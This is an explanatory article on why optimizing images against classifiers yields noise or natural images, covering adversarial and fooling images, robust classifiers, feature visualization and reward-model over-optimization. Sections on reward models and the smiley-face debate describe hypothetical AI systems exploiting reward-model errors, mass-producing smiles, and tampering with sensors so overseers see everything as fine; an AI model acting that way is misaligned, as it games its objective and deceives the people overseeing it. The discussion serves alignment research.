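# Perceptually Aligned Gradients and Generative Priors: When Optimizing Against a Classifier Gives Noise and When It Gives Natural Images

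## What it means to optimize an image against a classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into classes such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". It takes a picture as a list of numbers, three color values per pixel, and computes a number called the class score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Developers set the scoring rule by running the network on a large set of labeled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until the correct class usually scores highest.

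Researchers also run the procedure in the other direction, freezing the weights and adjusting the image to maximize the score of one chosen class. With an ordinary classifier, the result is usually colored static that the network labels with high confidence. With certain other classifiers, or a different way of adjusting the image, a similar search produces a recognizable image. Researchers still disagree about why the results differ. The question matters beyond image recognition because much of AI training also searches for outputs that a trained network scores highly.

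### Climbing a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the procedure for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The search starts from a blank image. At each step the computer works out how fast the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The list of those rates is the input gradient, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the effect of each weight during training, yields it in a single pass. The image then moves a little way in that direction, and the cycle repeats. For an image x, a score s and a step size ε, one step is:

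x_new = x + ε · ∇s(x)

Optimizing an image against a classifier means performing gradient ascent on the image's pixels. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score rather than the class probability, because a search can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. Other researchers do maximize the probability. Both are learned scores, meaning numbers that a trained network computes for an input.

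*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), includes an example of the bare procedure. They started from random pixels and adjusted them to increase the "bell pepper" output of a well-known classifier. The network classified the final image as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained noise. Such an image is an adversarial optimum, an input with a very high learned score that people judge to lack the thing the score should detect.

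If the search starts from a photograph and stops early, it produces an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use that term for an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In one demonstration, which needs no deep network, they fitted a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much, and the pattern of shifts does not look related to 3s or 7s.

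If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average magnitude of m, and every pixel changes by ε in the helpful direction, the score changes by ε × m × n. Because this total grows with the number of pixels, many changes that are invisible individually can add up to a large change in the score.

### One objective, very different pictures

The bell-pepper noise reveals little about what the network has learned, so researchers added regularizers, which are extra terms or operations that favor smooth, photograph-like images. They penalized abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, blurred the image between steps, or shifted it at random. Making images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network is called feature visualization. With regularizers, it produces recognizable material but rarely a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, describe segments of bell pepper scattered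 around the frame. They suggest that the network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or that a search that changes pixels one by one may add another patch of skin more easily than it can assemble a single pepper.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) kept the same goal but searched over the input to a generator instead of over pixels. The generator is a network that turns a short code, called the latent, into a realistic image. In this paper the latent had 4,096 numbers. At each step, the generator draws an image from the latent, the classifier scores it, and the gradient runs back through both networks to show how to change the latent. The resulting images have more natural colors and a more realistic overall structure than those from pixel search. The difference is easy to see, but the comparison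 is subjective, as acknowledged in the 2019 survey, which was written by three of the method's developers. Searching this way favors images that are likely under a generative model, and a preference of this kind is called a generative prior.

The resulting image can also depend on the classifier. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) ran pixel ascent toward a chosen class on three networks, with the same limit on the total change to the image. With the ordinary network, the image became grainy. The other two networks were robust, meaning that small changes to the input do not change their predictions. One was trained on adversarial examples, and the other averaged its scores over many noisy copies of the image. With both, the image took on visible features of the chosen class. Researchers call input gradients that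 behave this way perceptually aligned. The images were still far from perfect. For example, a "solar dish" came out as several overlapping dishes.

A search can produce natural images without a generator or a robust classifier. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) worked with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a caption. Optimizing the pixels directly against CLIP gave noise-like patterns. They then wrote the image as a sum of layers, from a single colored square up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. This produced recognizable scenes with no generative training. The shifts and noise were not enough without the layers. The layers change which images the search finds without ruling any out, since the finest layer alone can in principle produce any image.

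### Policies and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that is trained to choose actions that earn more reward. When the policy is a language model, the action is usually a whole reply. There is no formula for a good reply, so developers have people judge which of two replies is better, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model's rating is used as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this signal "at best a proxy objective" and describes the training as prone to over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

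When a language model is trained against a reward model, the reward model plays the role of the classifier and the reply plays the role of the image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the risk that a policy trained on the learned reward alone will exploit the reward model's errors, which is why the usual objective also penalizes drift from the starting model. More generally, a function may be "right virtually all of the time on natural inputs", as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts it, and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones. But a language model already produces fluent text before any reward training, so training it may resemble a search through a generator more than a search through pixels.

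### The thin region of realistic images

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Nearly every point in such a space looks like static. The natural-image manifold is the thin region that contains the realistic images. Realistic changes, such as a change in a dog's pose or the light on its coat, move an image along the manifold, while adding patterns that photographs do not contain moves it off the manifold, or "off-manifold".

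Nobody can describe this region exactly, but several measurements suggest how thin it is. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variation in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 images. That count treats the region as flat and covers all ten classes together. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the natural images in each class with the images that an ordinary network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. By a measure that counts the directions in which a set varies appreciably, the natural images have about 10 dimensions and the network's set has about 3,060. By a second measure, based on distances between neighboring images, the figures are about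 20 and at least 500.

Salvatore and colleagues' headline comparison, 20 against 3,060, takes its two numbers from different measures, but the gap is large on either one. They found the network's images by starting from random static and adjusting it to raise the network's confidence past 90%, so the figures describe the images these searches reach and may not describe everything the network would accept. The images reached by search are the relevant ones here. Almost all of them look like noise, and the few recognizable ones come from certain classes of the most robust networks.

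### An example with 1,000 coordinates

If the score is linear, we can calculate what each kind of search does. For s(x) = w · x + b, the input gradient is the list of weights w, whatever the input. Simonyan and colleagues point out that a deep network is approximately linear for small changes around a given image.

Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates, and only two of them vary in the training data. The first represents the object being labeled and has a weight of 1. The second represents a background that often appears with the object, such as water with boats, and has a weight of 0.5. The other 998 coordinates are zero in every training example, but each has a weight of 0.1.

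Those leftover weights exist because training corrects a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always zero is never corrected and keeps its random starting value. Melamed and colleagues proved that in two-layer networks whose data lie in a flat subspace, the weights on the unused directions also stay where they began, and the input gradient along those directions is large. In photographs, the unused directions are combinations of pixels that hardly ever appear, such as a fine checkered pattern, because no single pixel is always zero.

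The squared length of the gradient is 1² + 0.5² + 998 × 0.1² = 11.23. The unused coordinates contribute 9.98 of that, or about 89%. The gradient's length is therefore about 3.35, and a step of length one along it raises the score by the same amount. Each coordinate moves by its weight divided by 3.35, so the object rises by 0.30, the background by 0.15 and every unused coordinate by 0.03. The shifts in the unused coordinates are tiny, but together they account for 2.98 of the 3.35 points gained. Their share depends on their weights, and with weights of 0.03 it would be 42%. It also grows with the number of unused directions, and real images have far more of them.

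The search can instead run through a generator that takes a latent of two numbers and outputs them as the first two coordinates, followed by 998 zeros. The gradient with respect to the latent is (1, 0.5), with a length of 1.12. A step of length one raises the score by 1.12, the object by 0.89 and the background by 0.45. The score rises a third as much as before, while the object and the background each rise three times as much. The static is gone, but a fifth of the new score comes from the background. Worse, the generator can output both an image with an object of 1 and no background and an image with no object and a background of 2, and the two score exactly the same.

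The alternative is to change the classifier by adding a penalty on the length of the input gradient during training. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) observe in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the squared length splits into a part along the manifold and a part off it. Training can shrink the off-manifold part without reducing accuracy, but shrinking the part along the manifold conflicts with accuracy because the classifier has to respond to something in the data. In the example, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by a factor slightly below one, and nothing counteracts the shrinkage. At a factor of 0.999, less than 1% of them remains after 5,000 steps.

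The penalty leaves most of the background weight in place, because the background helps to predict the label. Suppose the two active coordinates each have a variance of one and their correlation is 0.5. A least-squares fit with a penalty of 0.1 times the squared gradient length then lowers the object's weight from 1 to 0.91 and the background's only from 0.5 to 0.49. Pixel ascent on the penalized classifier therefore changes the image in almost the same way as the generator search did on the original classifier.

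| Step of length one | Score | Object | Background | 998 unused coordinates, combined length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, original weights | +3.35 | +0.30 | +0.15 | 0.94 |
| Through the generator, original weights | +1.12 | +0.89 | +0.45 | 0 |
| All coordinates, penalized weights | +1.04 | +0.88 | +0.48 | 0 |

Both changes therefore remove the noise without correcting the classifier's error, because background still raises an object's score. Reducing this effect would require training examples that show the background without the object, or the object without the background.

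## The view that a learned score's maximum is not what it was trained to recognize

One interpretation of the bell-pepper noise is that it shows what the network's score rewards. Developers trained the network on photographs of peppers, but it computes a score for every possible image, and a search for the highest score leads to static. On this view, a blur or a generator only hides the problem, and a strong enough optimizer will find it again. The argument is older than the image experiments, and an early version concerned smiling faces.

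### Hibbard's smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard asked how machines far more intelligent than people could be made safe. He wanted to give them values rather than laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that signs of human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had done. The recognizer would supply a learned score, which the more intelligent machine would optimize. Hibbard saw a danger in maximizing one number, because a machine rewarded for average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

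In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the network would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with smiling human faces. If it did, a machine with enough power might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a preference for drama over reason. He wrote that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human faces, and that the scenario requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to make that distinction.

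Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that cleverness does not help, because the machine does not check its scoring rule against what the programmers meant. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it about them, and by the time it can make them, correction comes too late. The vast number of objects that score as smiles then outweighs the programmers' frowns.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* turned this into a general argument about learning from examples. Suppose the training data consist of three smiles labeled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits every label, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces. Which rule the network learns therefore depends on how it generalizes. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and a rule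 classifies each as positive or negative, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules.

The essay includes a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about a network the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The held-back photographs had the same flaw, so testing on them could not reveal the mistake.

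Hibbard was right that a network can learn to reject smiley faces if its training data include them. But somebody has to anticipate them before the search starts, and the search can still reach inputs that the training data don't cover. Yudkowsky's essay also describes a failure that better recognition would not prevent. A machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Its score would detect smiles correctly, and the mistake would be using smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Experiments on image classifiers can test only for failures of recognition.

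Hibbard later changed the proposal so that the machine would keep updating its model of happiness based on people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then just mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded that his original idea was mistaken because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face objection was wrong, but said that his admission had made it moot.

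### Accurate on typical cases, wrong at the maximum

A similar dispute arose in October 2022. Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, had cited neural networks' convincing portraits of people who do not exist as evidence that machines can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He was asking about the image that gets the highest possible score for being a face, whereas a face generator draws typical faces.

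Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, defended the reply by arguing that withstanding optimization is much harder than modelling typical cases. A model of typical faces has to be accurate only on images that turn up often, because training doesn't penalize mistakes on images that never appear. A search for high scores favors whatever images the network scores highest, however rare, including any whose scores are far too high.

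Suppose a learned score is exact except on one input in a million, scattered at random, where it is far too high. If someone scores 100 random inputs and keeps the best, the chance of picking an overrated one is 0.01%. With a million inputs the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is 99.995%. The score is equally accurate on average in all three cases, and only the amount of searching differs. Gradient ascent can find such inputs with far fewer trials, because each step is guided by the score's slope.

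Gao thought the problem would remain even if perfectly diligent human judges replaced the learned score. An AI system searching for outcomes that the judges approve of could find ones that merely look good, and judges have more trouble telling the difference on harder tasks. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about the permanent smiles, because the problem comes from the limits of what the judges can see, and more classifier training would not fix it.

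The researcher Ege Erdil argued that the stakes in Grace's example are low. He guessed that one or two in a million of the generated portraits would look very unrealistic, but these would harm nobody, and the developers could learn from each one what to fix. If a single output could cause a catastrophe, a low average error rate would no longer limit the damage. Erdil also agreed that faces are an unusually easy case, because people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly but cannot judge a plan of action nearly as well.

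None of this means that every error in a score is dangerous to optimize. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, separated a harmless kind of error from a dangerous one in their own reply to Grace. Let U(x) be the true quality of an output x and S(x) its learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any x at all. Call the truly best output x* and the highest-scoring output x′. Then:

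U(x′) ≥ S(x′) − ε ≥ S(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x′ has the highest score. If quality runs from 0 to 100 and the score is never off by more than 1, the highest-scoring output is at most 2 points worse than the best one, however powerful the search.

The guarantee no longer holds if the score is accurate only on familiar cases. Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an AI system that tampers with the sensors people rely on, so that everything appears fine. A score trained on human judgments could be right in nearly every ordinary situation and still rate the tampering highly. They think differences between people's values are mostly harmless, since presumably everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

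The bound therefore requires a small error on every possible input, but ordinary tests measure the error only on inputs like those in the test set. Researchers can look for large errors in image classifiers by searching for images with high scores and showing them to people.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an early large-scale version of this search, looking for "fooling images" that people cannot recognize but a network labels with high confidence. They tested AlexNet, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits with a 0.94% error rate.

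Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's scores but not its gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each round it picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. If the altered image scores higher than the current best for any class, it replaces that image.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct version, every pixel had its own numbers, which started random and changed independently. In the indirect version, a small network computed each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used the indirect method to breed pictures by eye, and both people and AlexNet could recognize some of those pictures. So when the search produced unrecognizable images, it was not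 because the indirect method couldn't produce recognizable ones.

With either representation, half of the evolved images reached at least 99.99% confidence on LeNet after 200 generations, and none of the images looked like a digit. The direct representation was less effective on AlexNet. Its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. The indirect representation reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the confidence AlexNet gives to real photographs.

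The low figure for the direct version is due at least as much to the search as to AlexNet. Randomly changing separate pixels raises the score slowly. Nguyen and colleagues also obtained high-confidence fooling images by gradient ascent, so a classifier that resists a weak optimizer may still be fooled by a stronger one.

Many of the indirect images are bold patterns that visibly relate to the class. The "starfish" combines a watery blue with orange, the "baseball" shows red stitches against white, and the "remote control" repeats button shapes in a grid. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything typical of it. In many images, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the confidence, so the extra copies had been raising it.

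These patterns support the argument better than static does, because static might score highly through some numerical accident unrelated to photographs. Stitching and buttons are features that AlexNet learned from real baseballs and remote controls, but the search put many of them together in arrangements that no photograph contains. Learning these features was not enough to make the highest-scoring image for the baseball class look like a baseball.

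Some of the fooling images also worked on a second network, with confidence of 99.99% or more on both, whether the second network differed only in its random starting weights or had a different design. Other images fooled only the network they had evolved against. Networks that learn from the same data therefore share some errors, and comparing their outputs would not catch those errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried the remedy that Hibbard's reply suggests, training the network on its mistakes. They added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and ran the search again. LeNet learned to reject the old images, but the evolutionary search still produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. AlexNet was considerably harder to fool after retraining. The remedy can make fooling images harder to find, but a network that rejects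 all those found so far may still accept others.

### How much of image space a network accepts

AlexNet's first guess was wrong on 42.6% of its test photographs, so its errors might have been those of a poor classifier. Salvatore and colleagues revisited the question in March 2026 with much more accurate networks, including one that labels 94.78% of small test images correctly. They tried to measure how large the set of fooling images is, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had collected individual examples.

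They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as every image x to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9:

PM = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

An ordinary network often gives real test images a probability of 0.95 or more, so the threshold is about the same as the confidence typical for real photographs. To sample this set, each search starts from random static and raises the log of the class probability. The search resets any pixel that leaves the permitted range to the nearest limit, and it stops as soon as the probability passes the threshold.

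Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It takes the variance λ of the samples along each of their principal directions and computes:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 2. If one variance is much larger than the rest, the dimension is close to 1. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In a set with d dimensions, the share of samples whose second neighbor is more than 10% farther away than the first should be 1.1^(−d). That is 83% for two dimensions, 15% for twenty, and practically zero for 500. With a limited number of samples, this method underestimates large dimensions, so its results for the networks are lower bounds.

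The figures of about 3,060 and 10 dimensions for small images are participation ratios. The gap was even wider on larger images. Using a threshold of 0.8, Salvatore and colleagues found more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard ImageNet classifier and about 20 for the photographs.

This mismatch is called exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. As a rough illustration, if each direction allowed ten distinguishable settings, a set with 20 directions would contain 10^20 images and a set with 3,060 directions would contain 10^3,060. A search that stops at the first image the network accepts would then have essentially no chance of stopping at a natural one.

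CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, gave a similar result. A real photograph of a cat typically has a similarity score of about 0.3 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and random static scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6. The images they found looked like noise and spread over more than 135,000 dimensions. The same search with a caption of random letters also reached 0.6, and the dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that for the meaningful captions.

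The sampling method makes these numbers harder to interpret. Random static already varies in every direction, and the search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold. If a short move is enough, the samples will keep most of their initial spread, and the participation ratio will be high whatever the shape of the set. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence about the shape, though it is good evidence that confidently classified images lie close to almost any starting point. Salvatore and colleagues also measured that distance. For the sets with the lowest dimension, the squared distance from the starting static was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images. It fell toward zero as the dimension rose. Searches that started from real photographs travelled slightly less far than those that started from static.

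They then compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The higher the robust accuracy, the lower the dimension tended to be. Four of the networks show how the samples changed:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples looked like |
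|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise in every class |
| 43.21% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | Unrecognizable in every class |
| 60.04% | 307 for dog, 289 for horse | Recognizable for those two classes |
| 71.07% | 140 for horse, 133 for dog, 80 for deer | Recognizable for those three classes |

Even the most robust networks averaged a dimension of about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for real images. Another measurement also separates the samples from photographs, in which broad shapes carry much more of the variation than fine detail does. In the ordinary networks' samples, the two carry about the same amount, as in static, and the robust networks' samples fall in between.

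Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody can solve adversarial examples without first lowering the dimension. Their evidence that low dimension causes robustness is weaker than their evidence that the two are correlated. They did not train any network to have a lower dimension and then check whether it became more robust. Instead, they offer a simplified model in which each class is a random ellipsoid, and the squared distance from a random image to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. Low dimension could still be a by-product of whatever makes a network robust.

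The study supports the view that an unaided search usually ends in something people would not recognize, and it extends that finding to networks far more accurate than AlexNet. Because the searches stop at the threshold, it does not show what the highest-scoring images look like. The fooling images are better evidence on that point, since many of them reached 99.99%. The table also counts against the strongest form of the view. If every learned score had a meaningless maximum, searches that started from static should not have produced horses on networks trained for robustness.

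### Reward models exist to be optimized

Critics of Soares's reply immediately objected that nobody uses classifiers this way. A face detector labels photographs, and anyone who wants a new face uses a generator. A detector in ordinary use should be judged by its accuracy on typical pictures, and fooling images matter only if an attacker submits one.

A reward model has no such defense, because developers build it to be optimized. The usual penalty on drift from the starting model helps, but Gao thinks it makes optimization safer by favoring typical replies over better ones. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputes that a trained policy searches for whatever its grader would rate highest. Even if it doesn't, training still moves the policy toward replies that the reward model rates higher. The reward model therefore has to be accurate about those replies, which may be unlike any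 that its human raters compared.

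## The view that noise comes from searching pixel by pixel

The noise may arise because pixel ascent adjusts each pixel independently, even though neighboring pixels in photographs nearly always change together. On this view, an ordinary classifier already contains usable information about what a bell pepper looks like, but pixel ascent is a poor way to extract it. A search that also adjusted whole regions might produce an image of a pepper from the same classifier, without retraining or a generator.

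Part of the noise does come from how networks compute their gradients. Many image classifiers skip positions when scanning an image, or keep only the largest value in each small patch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, showed that each of these operations leaves a checkerboard in the input gradient, so some pixels change much more than their neighbors. They also found that a long search usually reveals some of what the network detects, but fine patterns still dominate the image. They thought the checkerboards were an important part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

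### The feature-visualization toolkit

The early remedies penalized fine detail. Total variation adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and it is large for static and small for smooth images. With a weight λ on the penalty, the search maximizes:

s(x) − λ · TV(x)

Blurring the image after every step works in a similar way, because a blur weakens the finest patterns most. Both methods also weaken real detail such as the edges of objects.

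Researchers also randomly shifted, rotated or rescaled the image slightly before each step. The search then favors images that score well on average across these changes. Suppose a linear score rewards a fine checkerboard, bright on even pixels and dark on odd ones. A one-pixel shift swaps bright and dark, so the pattern that raised the score now lowers it by the same amount. Over many random shifts the gains and losses cancel, whereas a pepper shifted by one pixel still looks like a pepper.

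Olah and colleagues combined random alterations with a search over wave patterns instead of pixels. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of these waves, from slow changes across the whole frame to stripes one pixel wide. In photographs the slow waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues rescaled the waves to have equal energy, so each step changed the slow waves far more than the fine ones. The images looked better and took shape sooner.

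This recipe worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The resulting images contained much more fine-wave energy than photographs do, a problem the researchers had not seen in older networks such as LeNet.

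Their own method, MACO, treats each wave's magnitude (its strength) separately from its phase (where its peaks fall). People recognize objects mainly from the phases, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and searches over the phases alone. Fine noise therefore can't become stronger than the fine detail in an average photograph. Other classifiers recognized the MACO images more often than the Fourier ones. Among images optimized against one ResNet, a common type of photograph classifier, a separate network correctly labeled 93% of the MACO images and 25% of the Fourier ones.

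For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, fixing the magnitudes halves the number of free values but still leaves about 75,000 to search. Salvatore and colleagues measured only about 20 dimensions for photographs of that size.

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) generated images with an untrained convolutional network. They gave it a fixed input of random numbers and searched over its two million weights. The network could eventually fit almost any target image, but it fit natural images quickly and static slowly. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports the same difference in speed for an even simpler untrained network.

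Ulyanov and colleagues had to stop the fitting in time. When they fitted their network to a cartoon with compression damage, the output after 2,400 steps showed most of the picture without the damage, but by 50,000 steps it reproduced the damage too. They also used the method to reconstruct photographs from the internal activations of AlexNet, with much clearer results than a total-variation penalty gave. These results show that AlexNet's activations retain a good deal of information about appearance, but matching the activations from one particular photograph is a different problem from searching for the highest class score.

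Nguyen and colleagues noted that the hand-made regularizers all match only the local statistics of photographs. A smoothness penalty can favor a clean patch of green skin, but it doesn't encode how patches fit together into a pepper. If the search produces a whole object, the information about its overall shape has to come from the classifier.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Direct Ascent Synthesis, which Fort and Whitaker introduced in February 2025, is therefore stronger evidence for this view than the earlier toolkit. It produced coherent scenes from CLIP with no generator and no additional training. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also found that an ordinary pixel search on CLIP gives noise, although the same search gave recognizable content on versions of CLIP trained for robustness.

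The method stores the image as a stack of layers, the finest of which has 224 by 224 pixels. If z_r is the layer with r by r squares and "up" enlarges a layer to full size, the image is:

x = squash( up(z_1) + … + up(z_224) )

The squashing function is a tanh curve that keeps every pixel within the permitted range. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers and the caption into another. The objective is the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. At each step, the computer does the following:

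1. It adds the enlarged layers together and squashes the result.
2. It makes copies of the image, shifts each copy by up to 56 pixels, and adds random noise.
3. It calculates how similar the copies are to the caption.
4. It sends the gradient back through the enlargement and adjusts every layer at once.

Fort and Whitaker used three CLIP models and 100 steps of gradient ascent. They drew scenes from captions and also did style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. They argue that networks trained only to judge images contain "powerful generative capabilities". Their evidence is mostly example images, so it does not establish how often the method succeeds.

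They also measured how much power the images have at each level of detail. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of frequency, so waves twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. Their images follow the same 1/f² rule, but the layers may produce it even without CLIP.

Suppose the gradient is pure static, with equal power at every frequency, and the layers are evenly spaced in resolution. Each value in a layer of r by r squares controls (224/r)² pixels, so a step moves the image that many times as far along any pattern the layer can represent as a pixel-by-pixel step would. Only layers above a certain resolution, proportional to f, can represent a wave of frequency f. Adding up 1/r² over those layers gives a total roughly proportional to 1/f. The wave's strength therefore falls as 1/f and its power as 1/f², as in a photograph. So the natural spectrum is weak evidence about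 what CLIP has learned, and the recognizable objects are much better evidence.

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, represented the image as a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position and builds up detail from coarse to fine. Their method's Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images departs from real photographs, was half that of Direct Ascent Synthesis. Its Inception Score, which is higher for varied images that another classifier labels confidently, was almost twice as high. They also used an adversarially robust starting point and added a term to the objective, so the way they represented the image may account for only part of the improvement.

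### Changing the coordinates and changing the maximum

Some of these methods change only the route the search takes, while others also change which images score highest. A short calculation separates them. Suppose an image x depends on a list of controls θ through a fixed matrix F, so that x = Fθ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the controls is Fᵀ∇s(x), where Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. One step of gradient ascent on the controls is:

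θ_new = θ + ε · Fᵀ∇s(x)

Multiplying both sides by F shows what happens to the image:

x_new = x + ε · FFᵀ∇s(x)

Pixel ascent uses the same formula without FFᵀ. This matrix stretches the step in some directions and shrinks it in others, which changes the path and where the search is after a given number of steps. If F is invertible, every image corresponds to exactly one setting of the controls and keeps the same score. The highest-scoring image and every local maximum are therefore the same in both coordinate systems.

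A row of four gray pixels illustrates this. Suppose one control sets the brightness of all four pixels, two more set the left and right pairs, and four more set the individual pixels. With seven controls for four pixels, F is not invertible, but the four individual controls can still produce every image, so the maxima stay where they were. FFᵀ multiplies the uniform part of a step by 7, a difference between the left and right pairs by 3, and an alternating light-and-dark pattern by 1.

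Now suppose the score has a single peak, at an image with one unit each of the uniform and alternating patterns, and falls by half the squared distance from that peak. The table shows how much of each pattern has appeared when the search starts from neutral gray with a step size of 0.1. The last row shows a pixel search that subtracts 4.5 times the squared amount of the alternating pattern from the score.

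| Search | Uniform, 3 steps | Alternating, 3 steps | Uniform, 50 steps | Alternating, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 27% | 27% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Layers | 97% | 27% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Pixels with penalty | 27% | 10% | 99.5% | 10% |

The layered search produces a mostly uniform image after three steps, but after 50 steps its image is almost the same as the pixel search's, including the fine pattern. The penalty keeps most of that pattern out however long the search runs, because it changes which image maximizes the objective.

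A deep network's score has many local peaks, so a search that takes a different path can also end at a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their Fourier coordinates led the search to different peaks or only sped it up. The images kept improving as the researchers increased the number of steps exponentially, so the search had not finished. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other regularizer turned off.

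The same distinction applies to the rest of the toolkit:

| Method | Effect on the highest-scoring images |
|---|---|
| Total-variation penalty, or blurring the image | Changes them, because fine detail now costs something |
| Random shifts, rotations or noise | Changes them, because the objective is now an average over altered copies |
| Rescaled Fourier waves, or blurring only the gradient | None |
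| Fixed natural magnitudes | Changes them, because most images are no longer allowed |
| Untrained convolutional network | Little, because it can fit almost any image |
| Layers in Direct Ascent Synthesis | None, apart from the limits on pixel values |

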